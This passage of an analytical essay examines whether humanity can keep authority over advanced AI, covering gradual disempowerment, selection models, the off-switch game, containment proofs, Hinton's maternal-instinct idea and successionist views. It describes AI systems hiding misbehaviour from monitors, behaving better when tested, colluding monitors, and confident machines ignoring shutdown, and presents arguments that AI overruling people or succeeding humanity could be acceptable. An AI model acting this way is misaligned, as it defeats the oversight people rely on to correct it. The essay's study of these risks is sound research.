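Domestication is a closer comparison, because the weaker partners are animals with lives of their own. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any one time, far more than any species of wild bird. But people decide when chickens breed and what they eat, and kill most meat chickens at around six weeks old. Being useful has kept chickens from extinction, but it hasn't protected them from harm or given them any independence.

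American horses lost their usefulness within a few decades. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920, when they still pulled ploughs and delivery wagons. By 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them, it had about 3 million. No one set out to eliminate the horses, but feeding them cost money, so owners bred fewer and sent many to slaughter.

The number of horses has since recovered to around 7 million, mainly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. In Mohseni's terms, care has partly replaced exchange, though for far fewer horses than before and only as their owners choose. Unlike horses, which never owned the farms or had any say in whether to buy a tractor, people own the machines that may replace them and can still decide how much of their work to hand over.

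## Could humanity lose its independence without a seizure of power?

People could lose their independence by handing their work over to AI one sensible decision at a time, much as farmers replaced horses with tractors without intending to harm the horses. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improved slowly and no system ever tried to seize power. They also think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

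### Why institutions serve people

Governments, markets and cultures serve people reasonably well at present, partly because people deliberately shape them by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions also serve people because they can't work without human labour and thought. An employer has to pay workers enough to keep them working. A government needs people to pay taxes, process forms and serve as soldiers. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers joined the crowds they had orders to shoot at, and the tsar abdicated within days.

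Cultures also need people to sustain them, so a belief that harms its believers tends to die out. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, required celibacy of all members, and only a handful remain. AI systems that write, argue and keep people company could keep an idea circulating even if it ruined everyone who held it.

This protection is easy to overlook because no society has run without human work. If AI did the work instead, the protection would weaken, and so would the influence people exert deliberately through votes and purchases. Some institutions already reward harm, as when a betting company profits from addiction, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. A loss of influence in one area would spread to others, since money buys political influence and shapes what people believe.

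Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer get what they need. They think disempowerment could become irreversible and even end in extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well.

### From wages to votes

In a typical rich country, personal income taxes and social security contributions make up about half of tax revenue, and most of that comes from wages. Suppose companies in such a country replace most of their employees with AI over twenty years. The former employees pay less tax and claim more benefits, so the government taxes AI companies instead. Eventually these companies pay four-fifths of all taxes.

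A general strike would once have emptied the treasury within months. Now it would cost the government little, while one large AI company can threaten to move abroad, which could force the government to close schools. When the company's interests conflict with the voters', as when both want the same land or electricity, ministers have a strong financial reason to side with the company. People can still vote, but the government has less reason to listen to them because a strike no longer threatens its revenue.

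Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which political scientists call rentier states. Medieval English kings summoned parliaments largely because they needed consent to new taxes. A ruler who can sell oil has less need for that consent. Kuwait, for example, has no personal income tax, and its ruling family has suspended the elected parliament several times.

Norway is the obvious exception. It had an elected parliament long before it found oil in 1969, and it is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. Institutions built before the money arrives may therefore outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its people to teach, nurse and run the oil rigs, and they still pay tax on their wages. No oil state has been able to do without human workers, so the comparison may understate the effects of full automation.

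Being needed doesn't guarantee people a say in how they are governed. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in Kuwait, for example, but they cannot vote.

### Would people stop it?

Voters could elect a government that taxes AI companies heavily and pays everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state instead of employers, while the state would no longer depend on them. Citizens could still vote out a government that cut the payments, so the arrangement would work as long as elections stayed fair and officials obeyed the winners. But a government that has little need of its citizens has less reason to maintain those safeguards, and AI could also give it new ways to influence what citizens believe.

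Competition may prevent even the owners of AI companies from stopping the process, although they can decide what to automate. An owner who insists on human managers may lose customers to a competitor whose AI managers are faster and cheaper. A country that restricts automation may likewise fall behind its rivals. Each of them might prefer everyone to hold back, but would be at a disadvantage if it did so alone.

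Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool under its owners' full control, the owners are the stronger party, and everyone else has to hope that the owners care about them. Humanity as a whole might still set its own course, but most people would have little say in it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. The feedback loops in the account by Kulveit and colleagues all make matters worse. Jedlička thinks this treats technology as if it developed by its own logic and society merely had to adapt. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

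Jedlička argues that fear of powerful AI could cause upheaval before any such AI exists, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a supposed threshold in AI development. He expects AI's future to include conflicts and reversals, and thinks a smooth slide into dependence is unlikely.

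Rich societies have sometimes given up a useful technology. After the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. But Italy then imported electricity from France, which generates most of its electricity in nuclear plants. A country that gave up AI might likewise buy what other countries' AI produced.

Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete, but he overstates how much Kulveit and colleagues ignore it. They argue that people might fail to notice what was happening or to coordinate to stop it. If people tried to use the state to protect their economic power, companies that profited from automation would spend some of their profits on changing policy and public opinion. Jedlička shows that people would probably resist, but not that they would win. They would have the best chance while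 their work was still needed, but the danger may also be hardest to see then.

### Helping people as insurance

Competition is central to this argument because firms and states that keep people in charge may lose ground to those that don't. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would also shape AI systems themselves, since developers copy the ones that do well and drop the others. He concluded that natural selection would favour systems that protect themselves and acquire resources, and would eventually favour AI over humans. The systems could spread this way without wanting to, as viruses do.

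Selection favours whatever helps an AI system spread, and helping people might do that. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. They start from Butler's suggestion that machines would be kind to people because they needed them, and find that needing people isn't enough to make machines kind. If a helpful system makes people richer, and people then support all AI systems equally, the helpful system bears the burden of helping while its rivals share the benefit, so selection works against it. Selection favours helpful systems only if people treat them better than others.

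They might do so after a breakdown. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. AI systems that share software or hardware could also fail together. Lo and Zhao call a family of such systems a lineage. An AI generation is a cycle of training and deployment that lasts between three months and a year. In each generation, a copy can either help people or put everything into making more copies. Helping reduces its growth by a fraction *c*. Each generation has a probability *p* of a shock after which every copy needs to be restored.

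Suppose that people restore only the copies that helped them, and that AI can't restore itself. If a share *f* of a lineage's copies help, its long-run growth rate is

*p* × log(*fh*) + (1 − *p*) × log(*m*(1 − *fc*)),

where *h* is people's capacity to restore each helpful copy and *m* is how fast an unhelpful copy multiplies in an ordinary generation. The logarithms are there because growth compounds, so one total loss wipes out everything a lineage has gained. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first shock.

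The growth rate is highest when *f* is *p*/*c*, or 1 if *p*/*c* is larger than 1. If the chance of a shock (*p*) is 2% and helping reduces a copy's growth by 10% (*c*), selection favours lineages in which a fifth of the copies (*f*) help. Those lineages give up 2% of their growth in generations without a shock, much as a homeowner pays for fire insurance.

In practice, people would restore some unhelpful copies by mistake, and AI might be able to restore itself. Let *s* be the accuracy of human targeting, so that people restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *R* be AI's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. If targeting is better than chance, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

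*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *R*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. In the example, accuracy of 95% reduces the share from 20% to about 15%. If AI can also do a tenth of what people can do to restore it, the share falls to about 4%.

Helping disappears altogether beyond either of two thresholds. Even if AI can't restore itself at all, human accuracy must be above

((1 − *p*)*c* + *p*) / ((1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*),

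which is about 86% in the example. Even if human accuracy is perfect, *R* must be below *p*/((1 − *p*)*c*), or about 0.20. So selection could stop favouring any help to people long before AI could do without them.

These figures assume that copies in the same lineage act independently. But copies often behave alike, and if they all did the same thing in each generation, the lineage couldn't reduce its risk by having only some of them help. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours either always helping or never helping. In the example, people would have to be more than 99.4% accurate for selection to favour helping, even if AI couldn't restore itself.

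People could do much better by rewarding helpful systems in ordinary times as well, for example with computing power. If a reward adds a fraction *B* to a system's normal growth, selection favours helping every time if (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*, where *s* is the accuracy and *c* is the fraction of growth lost by helping. With accuracy of 95%, a reward of about 11% would make up for a 10% loss. This works even if AI can restore itself, but only while people still have something to give that makes AI grow faster.

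### How the insurance could lapse

Selection would favour AI lineages that invested in their own backups and repair equipment if this protected them better than putting the same resources into helping people. In Lo and Zhao's model, this change is abrupt. Below a certain level of productivity, lineages invest nothing in their own repair, and above it they stop helping people entirely.

AI could also outgrow people's capacity to repair it. Suppose human accuracy is perfect and AI starts out able to do 2% of what people can do to restore it. If the number of copies grows elevenfold and people's total repair capacity stays the same, each copy gets an eleventh as much human help. The 2% becomes 22%, which is past the threshold, even though AI is no better at repairing itself. This dilution isn't inevitable, because one software patch can repair a million copies, but it would matter more for damaged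 chips or power lines.

Human targeting could fail too. Someone has to pay to find out which systems really help, but everyone benefits. Lo and Zhao model careful checking as an inherited human trait. If those who check gain nothing extra from it, they have fewer descendants than those who don't, and checking dies out. The model is hard to take literally, since human evolution is far slower than AI development and governments can fund checks through taxes. But companies are similarly tempted to leave the testing to someone else.

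The skills that people need to manage without AI might fade for much the same reason. In another part of the model, people who keep these skills have fewer children in normal times, but only they have any when AI fails. Selection then favours a share of independent people equal to the chance of a failure in a human generation divided by the proportion by which independence reduces the number of children in normal times. Suppose that reduction is 30% and there are 50 AI generations to each human one. If AI fails in 1% of its generations, selection favours independence for everyone. If it fails in 0.2% of them, the share falls to about a third. The more reliable AI becomes, the less reason people have to be able to replace it, which is why the hypothetical country ended up with no doctors who could run a ward alone.

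### Enough help to survive

Selection might keep some AI systems helpful and still leave people worse off each generation. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow faster and other AI activity makes it grow more slowly. For people to survive as AI becomes very abundant, the share of helpful activity must be above

(*d* − *g*/*L*) / (*b* + *d*),

where *b* is the benefit of helpful activity, *d* is the harm from the rest, *g* is how fast the human population would grow without AI, and *L* is the limit of AI's influence on that growth. If the influence has no limit, the required share is simply *d*/(*b* + *d*). If unhelpful activity does half as much harm as helpful activity does good, a third of all activity must be helpful. Selection in the earlier example favours at most a fifth.

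The human population then declines towards zero if AI can grow without human help faster than people can. In this model, AI can't drive people to extinction if it can't restore itself at all, because people repair it less as their numbers fall, and it collapses before they disappear. AI's dependence on people can therefore protect them from extinction even when it doesn't make AI helpful enough for them to thrive.

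Between those cases, survival can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when the shocks came. In these simulations, human population growth increased people's capacity to repair AI, which made helping them more worthwhile, but AI's influence also grew. Helpfulness passed the required level within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. In one run that ended well, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back long enough for people to increase their numbers, while a run that ended badly had only one shock in that generation.

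Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of values for the chance of a shock, the cost of helping, human accuracy and the required share. Selection favoured enough help for human survival in only 2.4% of them, even though AI couldn't restore itself in any. A reward worth 20% of normal growth raised this to 36.4%. Nobody knows the real values, so these percentages don't measure humanity's chance of survival, but they suggest that regular rewards would be more reliable than occasional repairs.

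People who survive in the model may still not be independent, because it tracks the number of people and does not represent who makes decisions. Chickens, for example, are very numerous, but humans control how they live.

### Breeding machines

Hendrycks's critics object that AI doesn't evolve like a wild animal. In a 2025 paper that Mohseni cites, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI's evolution to domestication. Developers can choose to copy the docile systems, just as farmers choose which animals to breed. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, scientists bred only the tamest foxes, and within a few decades the foxes wagged their tails and sought human company.

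This is a good answer to the claim that competition must produce selfish machines, at least while people decide which systems get copied. It is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, because a perfectly docile AI could still replace the workers whose taxes and strikes gave governments a reason to listen to them. Developers also select for what their customers want, and customers may care more about price than about anyone's independence.

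Breeders can select only for what they can detect. Rice farmers who weed by hand pull up whatever doesn't look like rice, and over many generations this has produced a barnyard grass that closely resembles young rice. Lo and Zhao report a similar effect in AI training. When researchers strongly penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

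Harsher penalties can make this worse. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a system loses 10% of its growth by helping people, 15% by pretending to help, and 20% by escaping human control. People misjudge one system in ten and penalize those they judge unhelpful. If the penalty is 10% of growth, openly selfish systems do best. If it is 30%, helpful systems do best. But if it is 90%, pretenders do best, because they always avoid the penalty, while helpful systems sometimes receive it by mistake.

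People would also have to keep selecting for helpful AI systems. If they stopped penalising unhelpful systems and supported all systems alike, helpful ones could quickly be outnumbered. If helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5% and there are 50 AI generations to each human one, the ratio of fully helpful systems to selfish ones falls to about 8% of its starting value within a single human generation. The decline can be much slower if people still favour helpful systems to some extent. In three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, the helpful share of AI activity averaged at least 87% over the first human generation after controls ended. Selection would eventually reduce that share to less than half, but people might mistake the slow decline for success.

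Mohseni calculates how strict the breeders would need to be. An aligned variant leaves people a share *x* of its resources, while a misaligned one keeps everything, and variants grow in proportion to what they keep. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and sanction it by taking away a fraction *σ* of its resources. The sanction can be any loss, including a developer retiring the system or customers abandoning it. Misaligned variants spread if the expected sanction, *σq*, is smaller than *x*.

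Suppose aligned variants leave people 10% of their resources, and misaligned variants lose an average of 15% of theirs to sanctions. Aligned variants then keep 90% and misaligned ones keep 85% on average, so the misaligned ones die out. If people wanted 20%, the same sanction would be too weak, because aligned variants would keep only 80%. The larger the share that aligned variants give people, the more strictly people have to police misaligned ones.

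One generous AI system could not protect everyone either. Mohseni finds that when several systems care about people, each has a reason to leave the giving to the others, because it is also satisfied by what they give. If systems grow in proportion to what they keep, a single poorly aligned system with substantial resources can eventually push people down to their old living standard or below.

People may need AI systems to do the monitoring, because there will be too many systems for people to watch. If the monitors come from the same population, misaligned ones may let other misaligned systems pass. With a fifth of the population misaligned, the expected sanction falls from 0.15 to 0.12, which is still enough. With two-fifths misaligned, it falls to 0.09, and misaligned variants start to spread. The tipping point is

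1 − 0.1/0.15 = 1/3.

Misaligned variants die out below one third and take over above it. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. That would stop the sanction from weakening as misaligned systems spread, but the monitors would still have to detect systems that might be more capable than they are and have good reason to hide their misalignment.

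## Can a weaker party keep authority over a stronger one?

Breeding and monitoring AI systems works only while the systems accept correction from people, who may understand less than the systems do. Geoffrey Hinton compares this to asking a five-year-old to supervise an adult. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him saying there are "not many examples in nature" of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

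In human societies, weak people often give orders to strong ones. An elected minister can dismiss a general who commands 50,000 soldiers, and a patient can refuse an operation that every doctor in the hospital recommends. But both rely on other people to back them up, including soldiers who would rather obey the law than the general. If a machine were stronger than all of humanity together, nobody could enforce human authority over it, so it would need its own reason to accept that authority. Russell suggests that uncertainty about what people want could give it one. Hinton has largely given up on authority and hopes instead that the machine would care about people.

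### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell wants machines that aim to satisfy human preferences without being sure what those preferences are, instead of pursuing a fixed objective. He thinks nobody can write down completely and correctly what people want. His machines would have to learn this from what people choose, say and leave alone, so an order to stop would be evidence that they had misjudged someone.

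*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) models this idea as a game between a human and a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her its plan and wait, leaving her free to switch it off. It aims to do whatever is best for her, but it doesn't know how good the action would be.

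Suppose the robot thinks an action would be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits for her decision, and she always knows whether the action is good for her, she will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by waiting, even though it thinks the action is probably good, because it learns from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a human who always chooses correctly. It gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

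Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she allows the good action with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*. This is more than 4 as long as *e* is below one third, so the robot would still defer to a fairly careless person. But the limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

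| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot waits if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.2% |

If overseers are right 95% of the time, a robot will accept their correction when it is 80% confident in its own judgment and ignore it when it is 99% confident. Authority that rests on a machine's uncertainty therefore weakens as the machine learns, even if the overseers get no worse. A robot completely certain of what the human wanted would defer only to a human who never erred. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the human signals her preferences to the robot. If she is less than fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

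Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a more general formula, for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The robot's incentive to wait is

*σ*²*r* − |*μ*|*c*,

where *r* is how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty and a more discerning human make waiting more attractive. If she pressed the switch at random, *r* would be zero, and the robot would have no more reason to leave the switch alone than to stand in a field during a thunderstorm.

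One example from the literature is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't know when to stop it. A machine that knew far more than any human might see every adult the same way.

The size of the possible loss matters too. If the bad outcome meant a loss of 500 instead of 20, a robot that was 99% sure of itself would still wait for a human who erred up to a third of the time. So a well-designed machine might keep asking permission for drastic and dangerous actions long after it had stopped asking about ordinary ones. This would help prevent extinction, but people could still lose their independence through thousands of ordinary decisions that machines made without asking.

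### What Russell's side can reply

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people may know facts that a machine does not. Even a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted could choose a disastrous action because it lacked information that she had. This is a good reason for a new robot on a hospital ward to listen to the nurses, but a weaker one for a machine that has read every patient's records and watches every bed.

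A better reply, suggested by Russell's own account, is that people's preferences change with experience, so a machine could never finish learning them. Even if it knew perfectly what someone wanted in 2022, it would still have to find out what she wanted in 2035. But Russell also sees a danger that the machine could gradually mould people's preferences until they were easy to satisfy, much as propaganda makes people content with whoever is in power. The machine would then be right about what people wanted because it had changed their preferences.

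The machine would also have to allow for human error. Russell notes that a machine assuming people were perfectly rational would conclude that anyone who lost a game of chess had wanted to lose. To learn from people, it needs an accurate picture of how they go wrong. But the more accurate that picture is, the more easily the machine can identify orders it would do better to ignore.

A defender could also accept the result. If a machine knows better than its overseers what they want, they are better off by their own standards when it overrules them. This may be true, and it would address the concern about material harm. But people would no longer be able to reverse the machine's decisions, and they would struggle to tell a justifiably confident machine from an overconfident one, since both would ignore the switch.

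Designers can't solve this by making a machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company that sold a hesitant machine might lose customers to one that sold a bolder one. The game assumes the robot can learn about the value of its action only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and decide for itself.

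Independence can be one of the things people want. A machine that had learned their preferences perfectly would have learned this one too, and would leave many decisions to them even when it knew better, as a sensible parent lets a teenager choose her own clothes. Russell imagines machines that volunteer to stand back so that people have to exert themselves. This is probably the best answer to the problem of the knowledgeable machine, because it does not require the machine to stay ignorant. But Russell isn't confident that it would last. Exertion is tiring, and he fears that people would make their machines a little more helpful each time until they depended on them completely, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. He also worries that someone who wanted to take over the world could build a machine without these safeguards.

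### Can a superintelligence be contained?

Before switching on a machine, people would like to know whether it might stop accepting correction. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that no test could determine this for every possible machine. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021.

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to work out from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. For any proposed procedure, someone could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop, then runs forever if the prediction is yes and stops if the prediction is no, so the procedure gives the wrong answer for that program.

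Alfonseca and colleagues use this to prove that a perfect test for harm cannot exist. They take any program, isolated from the outside world, and add a second step that harms people and runs only if the program finishes. For example, the program might search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and the second step might open a dam above a town. The dam opens only if such a number exists, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. A perfect test for harm could therefore settle the conjecture. The same method would reveal whether any other program stops, but Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

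The proof covers superintelligence because Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program. They also assume that people have already agreed on exactly what counts as harm, which makes the safety inspectors' task easier. Rice's theorem, a related result, implies that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent either.

But the theorem rules out only a test that gives the right answer about every program. Suppose an inspector rejects every machine that he can't prove safe. He will reject some harmless machines but never approve a dangerous one. Alfonseca and colleagues wouldn't count this as containment, because their definition requires the inspector to let every harmless machine run, but most people worried about superintelligence would accept a few false alarms.

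Engineers don't have to deal with every possible program, because they choose which ones to build. They don't need to solve the halting problem to see that a program that adds two numbers and then stops won't open a dam. Russell notes that companies routinely verify chip designs before production. People can also settle difficult cases without a general method. To show how hard the halting problem is, Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that among very simple computing machines with only five internal states, about 40 probably ran forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled every remaining five-state case.

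Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine that could help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way, because it would need to take in information about the whole world. Their theorem does not show this, though they may well be right in practice, since nobody knows how to prove that a large AI system trained on human writing is safe. The theorem applies equally to phone apps, and Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident that none will start a nuclear war. A superintelligence would be more worrying because it could do more damage before anyone corrected a mistake.

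### A mother and her baby

Hinton doubts that people could keep a superintelligence submissive. He suggested that technology companies instead give their systems "maternal instincts", so that the machines would treat people as their babies (Fortune, 2025). According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

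Hinton explained the idea more fully at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports him saying that a mother is much more capable than her baby, but its crying can determine what she does because her instinct pushes her to respond. A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code, so he wants designers to make one that wouldn't choose to remove such an instinct. A mother whose baby cries at night might wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because she knows the baby would suffer.

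A baby can't pay or threaten its mother, and she could walk away, but its crying still gets her to care for it. Parents who ignored crying left fewer descendants, so evolution produced parents who find it very hard to ignore. Relatives, neighbours and the law also put pressure on parents who neglect their children.

Even so, the instinct sometimes fails. In the 1770s the foundling hospital in Paris took in more than 5,000 abandoned children a year, many from mothers too poor to keep them. Parents also evolved aims other than looking after a particular baby, and these can outweigh the instinct when times are hard. Hinton seems to want something stronger than the human instinct. In a talk in Toronto, he said the machines should care more about people than about themselves, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*.

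A baby's influence is also narrow. Crying can get it milk and a clean nappy, but it has no say in where the family lives or whether it gets a vaccination, and its mother decides what the crying means. Most children grow up and make these decisions for themselves, but humanity would not outgrow an AI mother that was always far more intelligent. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto said that the machines should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential", which is kind but leaves the machines to judge what that potential is.

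No one yet knows how to build such an instinct. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligence would consistently put human safety first. Bird behaviour suggests one way an attempt could go wrong. A cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of a reed warbler's nest, then calls so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood. The warblers feed it until it is several times their size. Their instinct responds to the sound of hungry chicks, which usually means their own young need food, but they can't tell when it doesn't.

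AI training could produce a similar mistake. Developers often train a system on people's ratings of its answers, and Field reports Hinton's warning that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. A machine trained to keep people happy might learn to pursue signs of happiness, such as smiles and high ratings, which it could obtain without making anyone's life better. Tests might not reveal the problem, because a system that detects a test may behave better during it. Hinton calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that rigged its emissions tests.

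Hinton's argument about self-modification is sound as far as it goes. A machine that cares about people has a reason to keep caring about them, just as a machine that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on. But a machine with a slightly defective instinct would have the same reason to keep the defect. If it was certain that it loved people, it could dismiss their complaints as tantrums, whereas Russell's machine treats a complaint as evidence that it has made a mistake. Hinton's approach therefore requires designers to get the instinct almost exactly right before the machine becomes powerful, while Russell's is meant to allow for early errors. In Toronto, Hinton described his proposal as "the best I can do here, so far".

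### Would a kind ruler still be a master?

Hinton prefers mothers to assistants because "an assistant is someone you can fire", but you can't fire your mother (TechCentral.ie, 2026). He means this as a realistic view of how much power people would have. For anyone who accepts Pettit's account of freedom, being unable to fire the mother is the main objection to the proposal.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes that objection in detail in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He begins with a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that if computers took control, they might keep people as pets if people were lucky. Much of the research on friendly AI aims to make such kind treatment more likely. Sparrow replies that a pet with a kind owner is still a pet, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave.

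Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". The ruler has to justify its decisions in terms that people accept, and people must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort. A friendly superintelligence might consult people before acting and listen to their complaints, so its power might not seem arbitrary in Pettit's sense, but by assumption nobody could overthrow it.

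Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks humanity would fail it. People would know they survived only because the machine let them, so they would have a reason to flatter it, much as dogs try to please the people who feed them.

People have sometimes given a ruler almost unlimited power and taken it back. In an emergency, the Roman republic could appoint a dictator for up to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus defeated an invading army in 458 BC and resigned after about two weeks. For about three centuries, dictators gave up power on time. They had little choice, because their soldiers were citizens who expected to go home to their farms. By the first century BC, soldiers depended on their generals for land and money. Sulla used his army to become dictator with no time limit in 82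 BC, and Julius Caesar later became dictator for life.

A machine that ruled through human officials and soldiers would be in roughly the position of Cincinnatus. One that ran the power stations and commanded the robots itself would be more like Sulla, and could be dismissed only if it agreed to go. The off-switch game suggests when it would agree. With the same payoffs as before, a machine that was 99% sure its rule was good for voters would let them dismiss it only if it thought they chose wrongly less than 2% of the time. A machine that valued people's independence for its own sake might step down anyway, but people would still be relying on its good character.

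Sparrow thinks people would not be free even if a machine came with a guarantee that it would never want to act against humanity. In his view, they would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something so constrained would count as a real agent. Making its wishes permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent. He concludes that people have strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

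A follower of Pettit can say that a benevolent superintelligence would dominate people if they could not remove it, without saying the same of a democracy's army. Any such army could seize power if its soldiers wanted to, but few people would say that Denmark is dominated by its army. A coup would need the agreement of thousands of people, who risk prison if it fails, while a single superintelligence would need nobody's agreement and would have nobody to fear. The argument leaves open whether people should mind being dominated by a benevolent machine.

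### If people were happy anyway

Sparrow's critics can accept that people would be dominated but deny that this would be a disaster. Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, argues that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. The comparison with God is useful. Someone who believes in an all-powerful God believes that he could interfere in her life whenever he chose and she couldn't stop him. God dominates her by Pettit's test, but most believers find the idea comforting. But they also usually believe that God is perfectly good and can't become otherwise, and no engineer could promise that about a machine.

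Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by how well people's lives go, have a more general reason to disagree with Sparrow. They value freedom because it usually makes lives better. If a machine cured most diseases, ended poverty and left people to enjoy themselves, it would be strange to prefer a world where millions of children died so that adults could live without a ruler. Several million Indians already make a trade of this kind. They can vote at home but live in the Gulf monarchies, where they can't, because the wages are better.

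Most of those workers can go home, though, and can compare the two countries for themselves, whereas people ruled by a machine could do neither. Even if welfare is all that matters, someone has to decide what it consists of, and a ruler that can't be removed can't be corrected if it decides wrongly. Alfonseca and colleagues repeat Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that is told to maximise happiness and finds it more efficient to destroy all life and run computer simulations of happy thoughts. People's contentment wouldn't be good evidence that a machine had decided correctly, since it could have moulded their preferences, as Russell fears. Utilitarians therefore have a practical reason to want the power to dismiss a ruler, but they could give it up if they were sure enough of the machine.

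### Worthy successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected intelligent machines to surpass and eventually displace humanity. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he argued that people should regard these machines as their children. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them and do things they never could. In a later book, he wrote that people should give the machines every advantage and step aside once humans had nothing more to contribute.

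The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, holds a similar view. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable. His reasons were that no single body speaks for humanity or decides how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to be proud of the result as their offspring or horrified by it.

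The last step of his argument, that intelligence brings power, is doubtful. But even if succession is inevitable in the long run, that doesn't make it good or mean that people should hurry it along, just as the inevitability of death doesn't mean that people should stop trying to avoid it.

Moravec's comparison with children is stronger because it explains why someone might welcome successors. A person who cares about knowledge, beauty or kindness may not mind whether humans or machines carry them on. But children inherit many traits from their parents that nobody had to design, including the ability to enjoy music and to be hurt, and a machine might have neither of these abilities. If machines had no experiences at all, a galaxy full of them would contain no happiness. International Business Times UK reports that Hinton thinks some systems may already have experiences, but other scientists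 dispute this.

Greater intelligence alone would not make a successor worthy. Hinton told his audience in Tenerife that people deny chickens rights because they think themselves cleverer. He questioned whether intelligence should decide who deserves more rights, since humans may soon not be the most intelligent beings.

Children also replace their parents only as the parents grow old and die, usually without pushing them out. Moravec and Sutton may step aside themselves, but they can't consent for eight billion other people. If humanity keeps its independence, it can still decide in a thousand years to hand the world over to machines it has come to know well, but it may not be able to take the world back if it hands it over too early and the machines turn out to be unworthy.

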